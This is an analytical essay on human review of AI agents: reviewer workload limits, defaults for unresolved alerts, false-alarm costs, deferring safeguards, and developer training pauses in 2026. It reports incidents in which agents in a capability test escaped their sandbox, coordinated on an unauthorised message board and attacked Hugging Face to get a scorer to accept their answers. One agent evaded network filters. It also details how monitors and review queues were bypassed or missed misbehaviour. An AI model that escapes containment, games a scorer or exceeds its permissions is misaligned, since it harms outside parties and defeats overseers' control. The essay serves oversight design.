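The tiers need separate limits because some cases take much longer than others. Suppose a high-risk case takes 30 minutes and an ordinary one takes six. A reviewer with 360 minutes a day can then handle six high-risk cases and 30 ordinary ones. A single limit of 36 cases would allow a day with 36 high-risk cases, which is 18 hours of work. The reviewer could finish on time only by spending ten minutes on each.

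Suppose 1,000 agents produce the 500 daily alerts in the first example. To keep waiting times short, the developer wants no more than 120 alerts a day, so it can run only 240 agents until it hires reviewers or improves its detectors. Managers will notice the lost output and have a reason to fix the shortage. Without a limit, all 1,000 agents would keep running, the reviewers would rush, and perhaps nobody would notice the problem until a dangerous action got through.

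Managers may respond by raising the limit instead. A developer can guard against this by requiring evidence that reviewers still catch errors at the higher load. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend rotating reviewers and training them to recognise their own fatigue. Rotation requires more trained people than one shift needs, so it is difficult where few people have the expertise.

### When nobody can decide in time

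Even a well-staffed team will sometimes fail to reach a decision before an agent does damage, so the developer needs a default for when time runs out. The default can be to allow and record a routine, reversible action, but it should be to stop any action that might breach security.

OpenAI adopted a default of this kind in August 2026. When its monitoring finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

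Suppose a pause costs $50,000 in idle chips and staff time, and a real breach would cost $10 million if it continued. Pausing is worthwhile if the chance that the alert is real exceeds 50,000 ÷ 10,000,000 = 0.5%. A team that still couldn't explain an alert after half an hour could rarely be confident that the chance was below 0.5%.

A safe default also protects the quality of the decision. Jarmak cites a pathology study in which time pressure made errors from automation bias more severe, though not more frequent. Under OpenAI's rule, a reviewer who runs out of time can leave the alert unresolved and pause the work, whereas they would have to guess if the activity continued until someone objected.

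OpenAI also aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system first surfacing the activity, so the two targets together allow up to an hour before a pause. Control Room, the service that authorises OpenAI's research jobs, can then take up to 35 seconds to stop a model's output, according to Raj. An agent that acts every ten seconds could take 360 actions in that hour. A person was reviewing the September escape within about 18 minutes, and Diario TI reports that OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning on its frontier models while it strengthened containment. Even 18 minutes is too slow for an irreversible action, so the system has to hold such an action until someone approves it.

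OpenAI's rule also relies on the teams to answer the page and carry out the pause. A developer could add a timer that stops the job unless someone clears the alert. OpenAI already has most of what this requires, because its monitoring systems can send stop requests to Control Room.

Jarmak recommends deciding in advance how much work to pause while a reviewer considers an action. If the agent carries on, other work may depend on the disputed action by the time the reviewer rejects it. If everything stops, one unclear case holds up unrelated, harmless work. The system should also refuse an outdated approval, since the agent may have changed its plan after the reviewer saw it. In an emergency, staff may need to bypass the review, and the developer should record who did so, why, and what they have to check afterwards.

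### What false alarms cost

If pausing is justified once the chance of a real breach reaches 0.5%, a developer could accept 199 false alarms for each true one. But staff who have cleared 199 false alarms may clear the next alert without looking properly. The harm from a false alarm therefore includes the loss of some attention that reviewers would have given to later alerts.

False alarms can make reviewers miss harmful actions even if the reviewers never tire. Jarmak notes that a false positive rate of 1% produces 10,000 false alarms in a million harmless actions. Suppose agents take a million actions a day, 100 of them harmful, and a detector with this false positive rate catches 90 of the harmful ones. It raises about 10,090 alerts a day, and the five reviewers can read 150 of them. If they choose at random, they find an average of 1.3 harmful actions a day.

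Suppose the developer makes the detector stricter, so that it catches only 70 harmful actions but wrongly flags only one harmless action in 10,000. The reviewers can read 150 of the resulting 170 alerts and find about 62 harmful actions. The stricter detector has lower recall, but the team catches almost 50 times as many harmful actions with it. If the risk scores are reliable, the developer could get much the same result by sorting the original 10,090 alerts by score and having reviewers read the top 150, keeping the rest for later investigation.

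OpenAI's monitoring of its internal coding agents produced far fewer alerts. IT Brief UK reports that the monitoring covered tens of millions of agent runs over five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many of them caused by OpenAI's own deliberate attacks on its system, and none in real use reached the highest level. A small team could carefully read that many conversations, about seven a day.

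A low number of alerts may also mean that a monitor is missing things. OpenAI checked its monitor against employee reports from other channels and found that it had flagged every reported interaction. Employees can report only what they notice, so this is weak evidence about well-hidden misbehaviour. Reviewers also need to read some cases that no detector flagged, which uses part of their 150 places.

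### Signs that review has stopped working

Review can fail long before anything harmful gets through. Reid and colleagues suggest tracking queue age, approvals per hour, time spent on each case and the share of decisions that reviewers overturn.

The age of the oldest alert in the queue is often more informative than the average wait, because reviewers who take the newest or easiest cases first can keep the average low while a difficult alert waits for days. Very short reviews are another warning sign. If a proper review takes 12 minutes, someone who closes 120 cases in a 360-minute day is spending an average of only three minutes on each.

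Near-total approval is harder to interpret, because a perfect reviewer will approve 99% of cases if 1% are harmful. At that rate, 300 cases have about a 5% chance of including no harmful ones (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), and a perfect reviewer would then have the same record as one who approves everything.

The developer can tell them apart by planting errors, just as it can test a detector with planted attacks. Suppose each of five reviewers gets 20 planted cases a month in the normal queue. At 12 minutes each, these take 20 hours, or about 3% of the team's 600 useful hours. A reviewer who approves everything will miss all 20. But results for one person are imprecise, so catching 14 of 20 is consistent with a true rate from about 46% to 88%. The developer should combine results across the team before changing workload limits, and treat a single poor score as a reason to look more closely.

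Reid and colleagues also suggest using real past cases. Experts first establish the right answer with plenty of time, and the developer then compares it with what reviewers decide under a normal load. If reviewers catch 90% of errors when they have time and 60% in an ordinary week, the workload is a likely cause, and giving them fewer cases would probably help more than further training.

The planted cases have to resemble real ones, or reviewers will learn to spot them. They also have to be rare, because reviewers who expect one case in ten to be a test will look harder than they would for a genuine danger. The system must not carry out a planted action even if a reviewer approves it.

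Reviewers can also lose the knowledge they need to recognise when something is wrong, because they get less practice at the ordinary work as agents take it over. Mitchell and colleagues trace this concern to Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper on industrial automation. Reid and colleagues recommend keeping some decisions for people to make. This takes time that reviewers could spend on the queue, but without it they may become worse at judging the most serious cases.

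Human review only helps if the system enforces the reviewer's decision. Jarmak built a queue in which agents had to wait for a person's approval, but an audit later found ways around it, including scripts that went ahead when a required component was missing. A developer can test enforcement by rejecting a harmless action and confirming that it does not run.

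## Deferring a safeguard and limiting the risk of delay

A developer may want to launch an agent today but need three more months to hire people to review the agent's alerts. Until then, it accepts a risk that the reviewers would have reduced. The developer can defend the delay if it has limited what the agent can access, an interim measure is already working, one person is responsible, and the permission to run without reviewers has an expiry date and will end early if a stated event occurs.

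The limit on exposure has to protect outsiders as well as the developer. When OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, some of the harm from OpenAI's missing safeguards fell on a company that had no say in them. Someone also has to test the interim measure, because monitoring an agent doesn't help if its alerts go to an inbox that nobody reads at night. The person responsible for the deferral needs the power to end it as well as a duty to monitor it. The decision to defer has to be reviewed on the expiry date, or sooner if the stated event occurs. Staff should be able to recognise that event without debate, so "the agent connects to a system outside its permitted list" is better than "the risk becomes unacceptable".

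### How US agencies defer software repairs

Government IT departments have a similar problem, since their software has more flaws than they can repair at once. On 10 June, CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, issued a directive requiring federal agencies to fix high-risk flaws quickly while deferring lower-risk ones. The deadline depends on whether the public can reach the system, whether attackers already exploit the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, and whether it would give them partial or total control. CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* lists all 16 combinations of these factors.

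| Public can reach the system | Attack can be automated | No known attacks, partial control | No known attacks, total control | Known attacks, partial control | Known attacks, total control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Next upgrade | Next upgrade | 14 days | 14 days |
| No | Yes | 60 days | 60 days | 14 days | 3 days and a check |
| Yes | No | 60 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days and a check |
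| Yes | Yes | 14 days | 3 days | 3 days | 3 days and a check |

The check is a search for signs that an intruder has already got in, since repairing the flaw would not remove one.

Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* describes a directive that gives agencies more time to fix a flaw if they reduce the risk in the meantime, and less if the danger grows. Suppose a public server has a flaw that would give attackers total control through an automated attack, but nobody is known to have used it. The agency has three days to fix it, or 60 if it takes the server off the public internet. If CISA then adds the flaw to its list of flaws that attackers are using, the deadline returns to three days and the agency must also look for intruders. The directive also requires agencies to assign roles and track their repairs.

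Few flaws are urgent. According to Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04 FAQ vulnerability remediation impact*, CISA's first analysis of one large agency put only 1% of cases in the three-day group and found that over 60% could wait for the next upgrade. An agency with similar proportions could concentrate on the 1% and defer more than half of its cases.

But deferring a fix to the "next upgrade" sets no date, so a system with no planned upgrade could keep its flaw for years. The table also treats each flaw separately, whereas OpenAI's models combined several weaknesses that might each have looked minor. Even a deadline does not guarantee a repair. Tenable cites a Verizon report which found that organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on CISA's list in 2025, down from 38% the year before.

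An AI developer could set deadlines for its safeguards by asking similar questions. Can outsiders use the model? Has it already taken the harmful action that the safeguard is meant to prevent, in a test or in use? Could it repeat that action thousands of times without help? How much could it damage or control? If the model has already taken the action, the developer should shorten the deadline at once, even if nobody has been hurt.

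### The arithmetic of a 90-day delay

Suppose that a harm has a 2% chance of happening in a year, and that the missing safeguard would prevent it. If the hazard, meaning the chance of harm per day, stays constant, a 90-day delay adds a risk of

0.02 × 90 ÷ 365 ≈ 0.0049, or about 0.49%.

An interim measure that halves the hazard from the first day brings this down to about 0.25%. If the measure takes ten days to set up, the developer has ten days at the full hazard and 80 at half of it, which adds

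0.02 × (10 + 80 ÷ 2) ÷ 365 ≈ 0.27%.

If the harm would cost $1 billion, a delay with no interim measure has an expected cost of $4.9 million. An interim measure that works from the first day saves half of that, so it is worth up to about $2.5 million. The developer should defer the safeguard only if waiting saves more than the remaining expected harm of about $2.5 million plus the cost of the interim measure.

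A manager who sees one request at a time may approve many deferrals, because a 0.49% risk sounds small. Ten independent deferrals with this risk, all running at once without interim measures, give about a 4.8% chance of at least one harm. Whoever approves the next deferral therefore needs to see every open one, and the company needs a limit on their combined risk.

### When the hazard does not stay constant

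The calculation assumes that day 90 is no more dangerous than day 1. A developer that keeps training a model, or gives it better tools, can't assume this. If the hazard doubles every 45 days, the delay adds as much risk as 195 days at the starting level:

45 ÷ ln 2 × (2² − 1) ≈ 195 days, and 0.02 × 195 ÷ 365 ≈ 1.07%.

With the interim measure halving the hazard, the risk is now 0.53%, slightly more than the developer would have accepted with a constant hazard and no interim measure.

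Wider use can raise the risk even faster. Suppose the hazard is proportional to the number of users, and on day 30 the developer opens the model to ten times as many people. Even if the expiry date stays the same, the delay then adds as much risk as 30 + 60 × 10 = 630 days at the original level, or about 3.5%, which is seven times what the manager approved.

A developer that defers a safeguard can limit the deferral by total use as well as by days. If it approves 90 days for one million users, it has accepted 90 million user-days of risk. By day 30, it has used 30 million. If the number of users then grows to ten million, the remaining 60 million user-days last six days, so the deferral ends on day 36 unless someone approves a larger risk. For a model that is becoming more capable, the developer can also set a capability test score that ends the deferral as soon as the model reaches it.

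The hazard can also rise without a new model or more users. In OpenAI's case, one agent left a note in May asking others for a missing file. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reported that METR and Redwood Research, which studied the events of July, identified 1,200 agents that had sent 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them went on to take part in the attack on Hugging Face. Agents passed on their discoveries, so later agents started with advantages the first ones lacked. Daniel Alabi, an engineering professor quoted by Ramesh (2026) in *When the sandbox won't hold*, thinks OpenAI relied too much on a judgement it made at the start of the test. He argues that each new ability a model gains during a long task should lead to a new decision about its tools and whether the task should continue.

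### What Anthropic's interim clause allowed

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in May 2025 allowed for interim measures if a model needed the stricter ASL-3 safeguards before they were ready. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve measures that were faster or simpler to introduce, as long as they provided the same level of assurance. To guard against misuse, Anthropic might block some of the model's answers, use a weaker model for questions in a dangerous field, or make its automated monitoring more sensitive. To guard against theft, it might keep the model's weights on an isolated network used for nothing else.

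Anthropic could therefore keep offering a model without the intended safeguards, but only if interim measures reduced the risk by at least as much. If the full safeguard removed 90% of a hazard, an interim measure that only halved it would not qualify. Where no interim measure was good enough, the company had to withdraw the model and offer a less capable one, or delete the weights if the problem was security. It also promised to pause training any model at least as capable as the one that needed ASL-3 security until that security was in place. It expected to need the harsher steps rarely.

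This standard is demanding on paper, but the two people who approved a measure also judged whether it was equivalent. Much depended on their judgement, because it is hard to show that a more sensitive monitor gives the same assurance as a full set of filters. They had to share their plan with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but the clause did not require either body's consent.

The clause also had no expiry date. It required Anthropic to act "promptly" but set no number of days. Under a footnote, the company would choose, among measures that were safe enough, the one that changed the customer's experience least. This avoids needless disruption but, as with other stopgaps, weakens the pressure to finish the permanent measure. A fixed date would have helped maintain that pressure.

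### OpenAI's decisions before the attack on Hugging Face

Two safeguards were missing when OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, because of earlier choices by OpenAI. The models were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws, and OpenAI ran it without the filters that block such work for customers. OpenAI had also concentrated its monitoring of models' reasoning on internal use of frontier models and on frontier reinforcement learning runs, which it said it had considered the riskiest workloads. The monitors did not run on the tests involved in the attack, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

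Each choice made some sense alone, but together they left a capable model with neither filters nor reasoning monitors, so OpenAI depended on the sandbox and ordinary network security. Monitoring the tests might not have taken much compute. If capability tests used 2% of a developer's inference compute, monitoring all of them at OpenAI's later estimate of a 20% overhead would raise its total inference compute by only 0.4%.

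OpenAI's technical report on the incident makes it possible to follow what staff knew and did over the next two months.

| Date in 2026 | What staff knew | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Research continued, and the leaders of the July response were unaware of the board |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged a network scan, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run and the message board | On-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
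| 5–6 July | After a shared software service crashed, responders found that someone had taken administrator control of it | OpenAI rebuilt the service, withdrew shared credentials and blocked the known routes |
| 7 July | OpenAI had closed the routes it knew about | Cyber tests resumed |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual use of the service's credentials | OpenAI began stopping ExploitGym runs and investigating |

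Agents had regained internet access by 8 July and broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had attacked it. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether the attack had affected its data. OpenAI did not find evidence that its agents might be responsible until 20 July, 12 days after they had regained internet access. It then stopped the remaining tests and began the review of research workloads described earlier.

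The fixes of 5 and 6 July were effectively an interim measure. They closed known weaknesses, but the agents kept the same task and the same reasons to look for new weaknesses. OpenAI resumed the tests a day later, and the fixes failed within about another day. Even a short trial with a few closely watched agents might have revealed the problem before OpenAI restarted the full set of tests.

### The case for testing without safeguards

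OpenAI had a good reason to remove its filters. According to its first account of the attack, *Hugging Face model evaluation security incident*, it was trying to estimate the models' maximum cyber ability. A filter that stops a model from attempting an attack also hides whether the model could have succeeded. The developer might then conclude that the model is harmless and give it weak protection.

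Anthropic made the same argument in its 2025 policy. It assumed that attackers might bypass a model's safeguards or steal its weights, so it required tests on versions without safety mechanisms that could hide dangerous abilities. A thief would remove those mechanisms, so testing with them in place would not measure what the thief could do with the model.

Not every safeguard has to be off during a capability test. A filter that blocks hacking must be off in a hacking test, but a monitor that only reads the record and alerts a person can stay on because it doesn't change what the model can do. Instructions to stay within the task may affect the score slightly, and a developer can measure the effect by running the test with and without them.

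After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model attacks computers outside its task. OpenAI reports that the rate of these attacks could fall more than 100-fold when the model runs with the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT uses for customers. In early experiments, a second model that reviews risky actions before they run would also have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record OpenAI checked. OpenAI designed these experiments after it knew what had gone wrong, so the protections may work less well against a new kind of misbehaviour. The results still suggest that a developer can measure dangerous abilities without removing every protection.

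A developer that turns off a safeguard for a test can end the deferral when the test finishes. Until then, it should strengthen its other safeguards, for example by monitoring every action and giving the test its own network. In ExploitGym, OpenAI also gave some agents far more time to reason than its customers can buy, to find the limits of their ability. Agents that reasoned for longer were more likely to join the message board. A developer could start with a lower limit on reasoning time and raise it only while the agents stay within their task.

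### What staff could have known

OpenAI acknowledged in its technical report that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, but its blog post from the same day says they "should have". The difference matters because hindsight makes any warning look clearer than it was.

The staff on call on 27 June could see at the time that the scan was outside the agents' task. It was in OpenAI's own research network, and responders had traced it to agents using a software service as a message board. The staff did have some reason to stay calm, since an agent in a hacking test is supposed to scan for weaknesses, and a company that stopped the test after every scan would never finish it. The warning would have been much stronger if they had known that another team had seen forbidden internet access a month earlier.

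By 5 July OpenAI had even stronger evidence, about how the agents behaved as well as about its software. The agents had taken control of a system they were not supposed to touch, so it was reasonable to expect further attempts even without knowing which flaw they would use next. Blocking the routes that responders had found was still a normal reaction to a break-in, and nobody could have repaired in advance the unknown flaw that agents used after the tests resumed.

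Responders had identified the message board on 27 June, but on 5 July the leaders of the response still did not know that it existed or why messages between agents mattered. They treated the event mainly as a security failure in one service. Someone could have written a note linking the three observations with the information available at the time.

Other facts emerged only from the later investigation. ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The figures on unsolved tasks existed before the attack, but their connection with the agents' search for a way out became clear only afterwards. The agents' motive was even harder to foresee. METR and Redwood told Forlini that the agents already had a way to produce the answers, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to make the automated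 scorer accept those answers as legitimately obtained.

The replay described earlier, in which OpenAI's expanded monitoring raised the alarm before the breach, also benefits from hindsight, because the company improved its monitors during the investigation to better detect the kinds of behaviour that had occurred. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, adds that recognising misconduct in one record is different from raising useful alerts across millions of them. Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026) criticises the method for another reason, that the AI agents that helped the outside investigators were unreliable. The replay shows that the evidence was in the records, but not that a monitor designed before July would have found it.

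The account of May and June also comes from OpenAI alone, because OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only 7 to 13 July. METR and Redwood could say a lot about how the agents behaved, but they did not independently review the decision to let the June run continue.

OpenAI has since begun to write down which events require a response. Its planned triggers include attempts to get past a security boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents. With such triggers in place, the staff on call on 27 June would not have had to decide whether the agents' behaviour was alarming enough to require a response. OpenAI also promises clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it, and is working on software that ends a test if nobody answers an urgent alert.

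### How a temporary exception becomes permanent

A deferral usually continues unless someone acts to end it. Suppose a manager approves a 90-day deferral, and at each expiry date there is an 80% chance that the company renews it for another 90 days. The average deferral then lasts five periods, or 450 days. With a constant 2% yearly hazard, it adds about 2.5% risk, a total nobody decided to accept, instead of the 0.49% from a single period.

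Ending an exception also becomes harder over time. Engineers build other tools that depend on it, and customers get used to a product without the delays or refusals the safeguard would cause. The manager who approved the exception may leave, and a successor may not know it was supposed to be temporary.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied a related process in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), about the US space shuttle that broke apart shortly after launch in 1986. On earlier flights, hot gas had damaged rubber seals in the booster rockets, and the design did not allow for such damage. Engineers examined it, judged the risk acceptable and recommended further flights. When the shuttle returned safely, they came to consider that level of damage normal and used it as the baseline for later reviews. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. In her account, people followed the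 procedures but gradually accepted more damage. She rejected the explanation that managers had knowingly broken safety rules to keep to the schedule.

The 24 safe shuttle flights before Challenger's last were much weaker evidence of safety than they seemed. If each flight had a 4% chance of disaster, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row would still be about 38% (0.96²⁴). Three months without harm are even weaker evidence for an AI developer. The chance of getting through 90 days without harm is 99.5% if the yearly chance of harm is 2%, and still about 95% if the yearly chance is 20%. A manager who renews a deferral because nothing has gone wrong therefore has almost no evidence about which figure is right. Near misses are more informative, provided that staff record them and don't treat each one as proof that the remaining safeguards work.

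Vaughan's idea fits the OpenAI case only partly. Staff let a run continue after agents had broken out of their task, and cyber tests resumed after a more serious breach. But normalisation requires people to know about earlier deviations and become used to them, and the leaders of the July response did not know about the message board. Vaughan's term "structural secrecy" describes that failure better. It means that an organisation's division into teams and levels can keep information from the people who need it, even when nobody is hiding anything. Staff who have become used to a danger need an outsider to question their standard, while leaders who never heard of it need a better reporting channel.

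Good records can help reviewers notice when a safeguard is repeatedly deferred or a limit is gradually loosened. A register of deferrals should list the first expiry date beside every later one, so that reviewers can see how often each deferral has been extended. Each renewal should include the evidence for it, the estimated risk since the deferral began and the name of the person who approved it. The developer should also keep old versions of its limits, so that a reviewer can compare the behaviour accepted today with the original standard and not only with last month's exception.

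The same register should include alerts that staff closed without acting, along with the reason. When responders at OpenAI opened the incident on 5 July, a search for the affected software service would have brought up the May observation and the June alert. Internal records are especially important for tests before release, since Küsters thinks the attack probably falls outside the reporting duties in the European Union's AI Act.

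A register can't include an exception that nobody noticed. For example, nobody had approved the eleven-month gap in Anthropic's biology filters, so an expiry date would not have exposed it. To find such gaps, a developer can have software list every system on which a safeguard is switched off and compare that list with the register each week. Any system that appears only on the software's list has an unapproved deferral, and the developer should either restore the safeguard or put someone in charge of the delay that day.

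## Slowing development when safeguards cannot keep up

Even after ranking its safeguards and deferring the ones that can wait, a developer may have more work than it can safely oversee. It can then add oversight capacity, start less work that needs oversight, or accept more risk.

Suppose a developer's new experiments need 14 safety reviews a month and its reviewers can do 10. After six months it has a backlog of 24 reviews. Raising capacity to 14 reviews a month would stop the backlog growing but never clear it. Halting new experiments would let the existing reviewers clear it in 24 ÷ 10 = 2.4 months. Halving new experiments would cut new reviews to seven a month, leaving time for three old ones, so the backlog would take eight months to clear.

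If the developer then goes back to 14 experiments a month with the same reviewers, the backlog will return to 24 within six months. In each 8.4-month cycle it starts 84 experiments, an average of 10 a month. It could have started the same number without a backlog by limiting itself to 10 a month from the beginning. A pause therefore brings a lasting gain only if the developer uses it to raise its review capacity or to reduce the number of reviews it needs.

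Halting development can add review capacity because it frees the engineers who were building models. If those engineers could do five more reviews a month, the backlog would clear in 1.6 months.

Accepting more risk would mean running the 24 experiments without review. If each has an independent 1% chance of a serious flaw that a review would have caught, the chance of at least one is about 21% (1 − 0.99²⁴). A developer might reasonably accept this for small experiments whose effects it can undo, but it should slow down when a flaw could let a model escape or let a thief copy the model's weights.

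### What OpenAI and Anthropic stopped in 2026

Both companies slowed parts of their work in the second half of 2026, but they stopped different things and set different conditions for starting again.

| Measure | Dates in 2026 | What stopped | Condition for continuing |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's first training pause | Two weeks, announced 18 August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Stronger research environments and wider monitoring |
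| OpenAI's largest planned run | On hold on 18 August | That run only | Tests of the safeguards in smaller runs, and more evidence of alignment |
| OpenAI's second pause | Late September to 1 October, after an incident on 20 September | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | Proof that it had closed a security gap, and more red-teaming |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | 28 September | Public release | None, since OpenAI dropped this version |
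| Anthropic's next model | November to January at least | Pretraining, the first and longest stage of training | Enough progress on security and alignment to satisfy Anthropic |
| Anthropic's waiting period | Announced 30 November | Use of new frontier models to improve their successors | 14 days after training ends |

Fortune (2026) reported that the August pause, which followed the attack on Hugging Face, was the first time OpenAI had stopped any development over safety. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company also shifted resources towards safety, but OpenAI's announcement does not give an amount. TechSpot pointed out that OpenAI never said when the slowdown had begun or when it would return to its normal pace. A return date would have put pressure on OpenAI to restart before it was ready, but the company could have published which alignment results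 it needed before the largest run went ahead. Without that information, outsiders can't judge whether OpenAI restarts that run too early.

OpenAI was more specific in September, after an agent in training got past its network filters and reached a public chatbot. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* reports that the safety case for the run had assumed the model could not reach the live internet. OpenAI stopped the run and later paused similar work on its most capable models until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and attacked the system again. These conditions directly addressed the assumption that had failed. OpenAI also decided not to resume training the model involved, even though the training process had correctly penalised the behaviour.

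The pause did not cover GPT-6.1 Astra. In CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, describes a trade-off between keeping a model within its permissions and stopping it from giving up when a task becomes difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra was less prone to giving up than earlier models but worse at staying within its permissions. Training to improve one could worsen the other, so extra time alone might not have solved the problem.

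Cancelling a release protects customers and spares reviewers from monitoring the model in public use. It does not reduce a backlog of training reviews if the developer immediately starts work on the next model. The further training that OpenAI planned for the same base model would also need oversight.

### Anthropic's delay and the staff it moved

In August Anthropic argued that its safeguards already prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). It had no plans to release an internal model that appeared stronger than Mythos, but it was not slowing development broadly. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that on 1 September Anthropic disclosed some pauses of its own. After incidents disclosed in July, it had stopped higher-risk reinforcement learning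 on unreleased models for several weeks and halted some cyber tests. OpenAI's and Anthropic's actions that summer were therefore more alike than their statements suggested.

The delay to Anthropic's next model went further, because pretraining produces the base that later training builds on. The company said that no incident had prompted the delay. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work over the previous few months, mainly from the reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference teams. It was moving more than 100 others. Each transfer moved someone from making models more capable to the work that had fallen behind, much like the engineers in the backlog example. New arrivals still have to learn the work, so the early gain may be small.

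Anthropic also began to require tightly restricted computing clusters for training and running its most sensitive models. It was revising its pretraining data and reinforcement learning tasks to improve alignment. The Straits Times adds that the company found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That number is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the issues were, but it suggests a large backlog of security work.

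Small-scale research continued throughout, so reviewers still had new experiments to check. Anthropic's pause on general releases was to last until the company could better detect misuse.

### When it helps to slow down alone

A developer that slows down by itself may let a less careful rival get ahead. A simple economic model of a race shows when the slowdown is still worthwhile. Let p be the chance that the developer is first to build a system capable of causing a catastrophe, r the chance that its system causes one, and q the same chance for its rival's system. If only the first system matters, the total risk is

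R = p × r + (1 − p) × q.

In an invented example, a developer has a 60% chance of being first, and its system would carry a 10% risk, while its rival's would carry a 20% risk. The total risk is 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 20% = 14%. If the developer slows down for a few months, its chance of being first falls to 50%, but it uses the time to cut its own system's risk to 6%.

| Developer's choice | Total risk if the rival's system carries a 20% risk | Total risk if the rival's system carries a 40% risk |
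|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 14% | 22% |
| Slow down without improving safety | 15% | 25% |
| Slow down and improve safety | 13% | 23% |
| Both slow down and improve safety equally | 8.4% | 13.2% |

Slowing down alone reduces the total risk when

p₁ × (r − r₁) > (p − p₁) × (q − r),

where p₁ and r₁ are the developer's figures after the slowdown. The left side is the benefit of making its own system safer, and the right side is the harm from letting the rival win more often. In the example, the two sides are equal when the rival's risk is 30%. A slowdown helps if the rival is less dangerous than that, and it always makes things worse if the rival is the more dangerous of the two and the developer wastes the time.

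The size of the developer's lead also matters, since a company two years ahead could stop for six weeks with almost no effect on p. But Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that US companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. A six-week delay would use up between an eighth and a quarter of a six-to-twelve-month lead over Chinese models, but almost half of a three-month lead over an American rival.

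Companies also have a financial reason to slow down too little. Suppose being first is worth $100 billion to a developer, and slowing down lowers its chance of being first by ten percentage points and the risk of catastrophe by one point. The slowdown costs the developer $10 billion on average, so its shareholders gain only if a catastrophe would cost them more than $1 trillion. Most of that $10 billion is not lost to society, because the rival collects the prize instead. A slowdown can therefore benefit everyone else even if it is a bad investment for the company.

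If both developers slow down equally, neither gives up its chance of being first, and the total risk falls much further than if only one slows down. But each would gain by secretly speeding up again, so they need a way to check on each other.

The model leaves out harm that a developer causes during its own research, before anyone has won the race, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. A halt stops that kind of harm immediately, whatever rivals do.

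### Commitments that depend on competitors

Both companies have written safety policies that take competitors' actions into account. Until February 2026, the footnote mentioned earlier let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a less careful competitor was about to reach a threshold. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

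There is a reasonable argument for such clauses when the danger is misuse. An attacker can choose the least protected model, so a strict filter on one model prevents little harm if an equally capable model has none.

The argument is much weaker for accidents inside a developer's own systems. Suppose two developers each have an independent 2% chance of losing control of a model in the coming year. The chance that at least one does is 3.96%, and it falls to 2% if one stops development. A rival's carelessness might therefore justify a looser filter for customers, but it gives a developer no reason to weaken the isolation around its own training runs.

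Anthropic no longer promises in its policy to pause, but Amodei still says it would stop if it concluded that AI could not be built safely. Mowshowitz argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei does not explain why he thinks the company would recognise that situation and act on it. The promise would be easier to believe if Anthropic stated which test result would make it stop.

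In *People must remain in control of the future*, published by OpenAI on 30 November, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman write that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost". They say the company increasingly makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards. Shared standards would reduce this uncertainty for cautious developers.

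### A measured limit and a waiting period

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed one such standard on 22 November. Developers would agree on a limit, measured partly by perplexity, and commit not to cross it until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. The measurement is the average of

L = −ln P(next token)

over a large sample of text, where P is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. This average is called log-perplexity, and a model that predicted everything perfectly would score zero.

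According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, OpenAI measured its models on a fixed sample of its own code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Models began consistently solving long-standing open problems in mathematics at about 0.76. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability given to the correct token rose only from about 37% to 47% as the score fell from 0.99 to 0.76. A small change in the score can therefore accompany a large change in what models can do.

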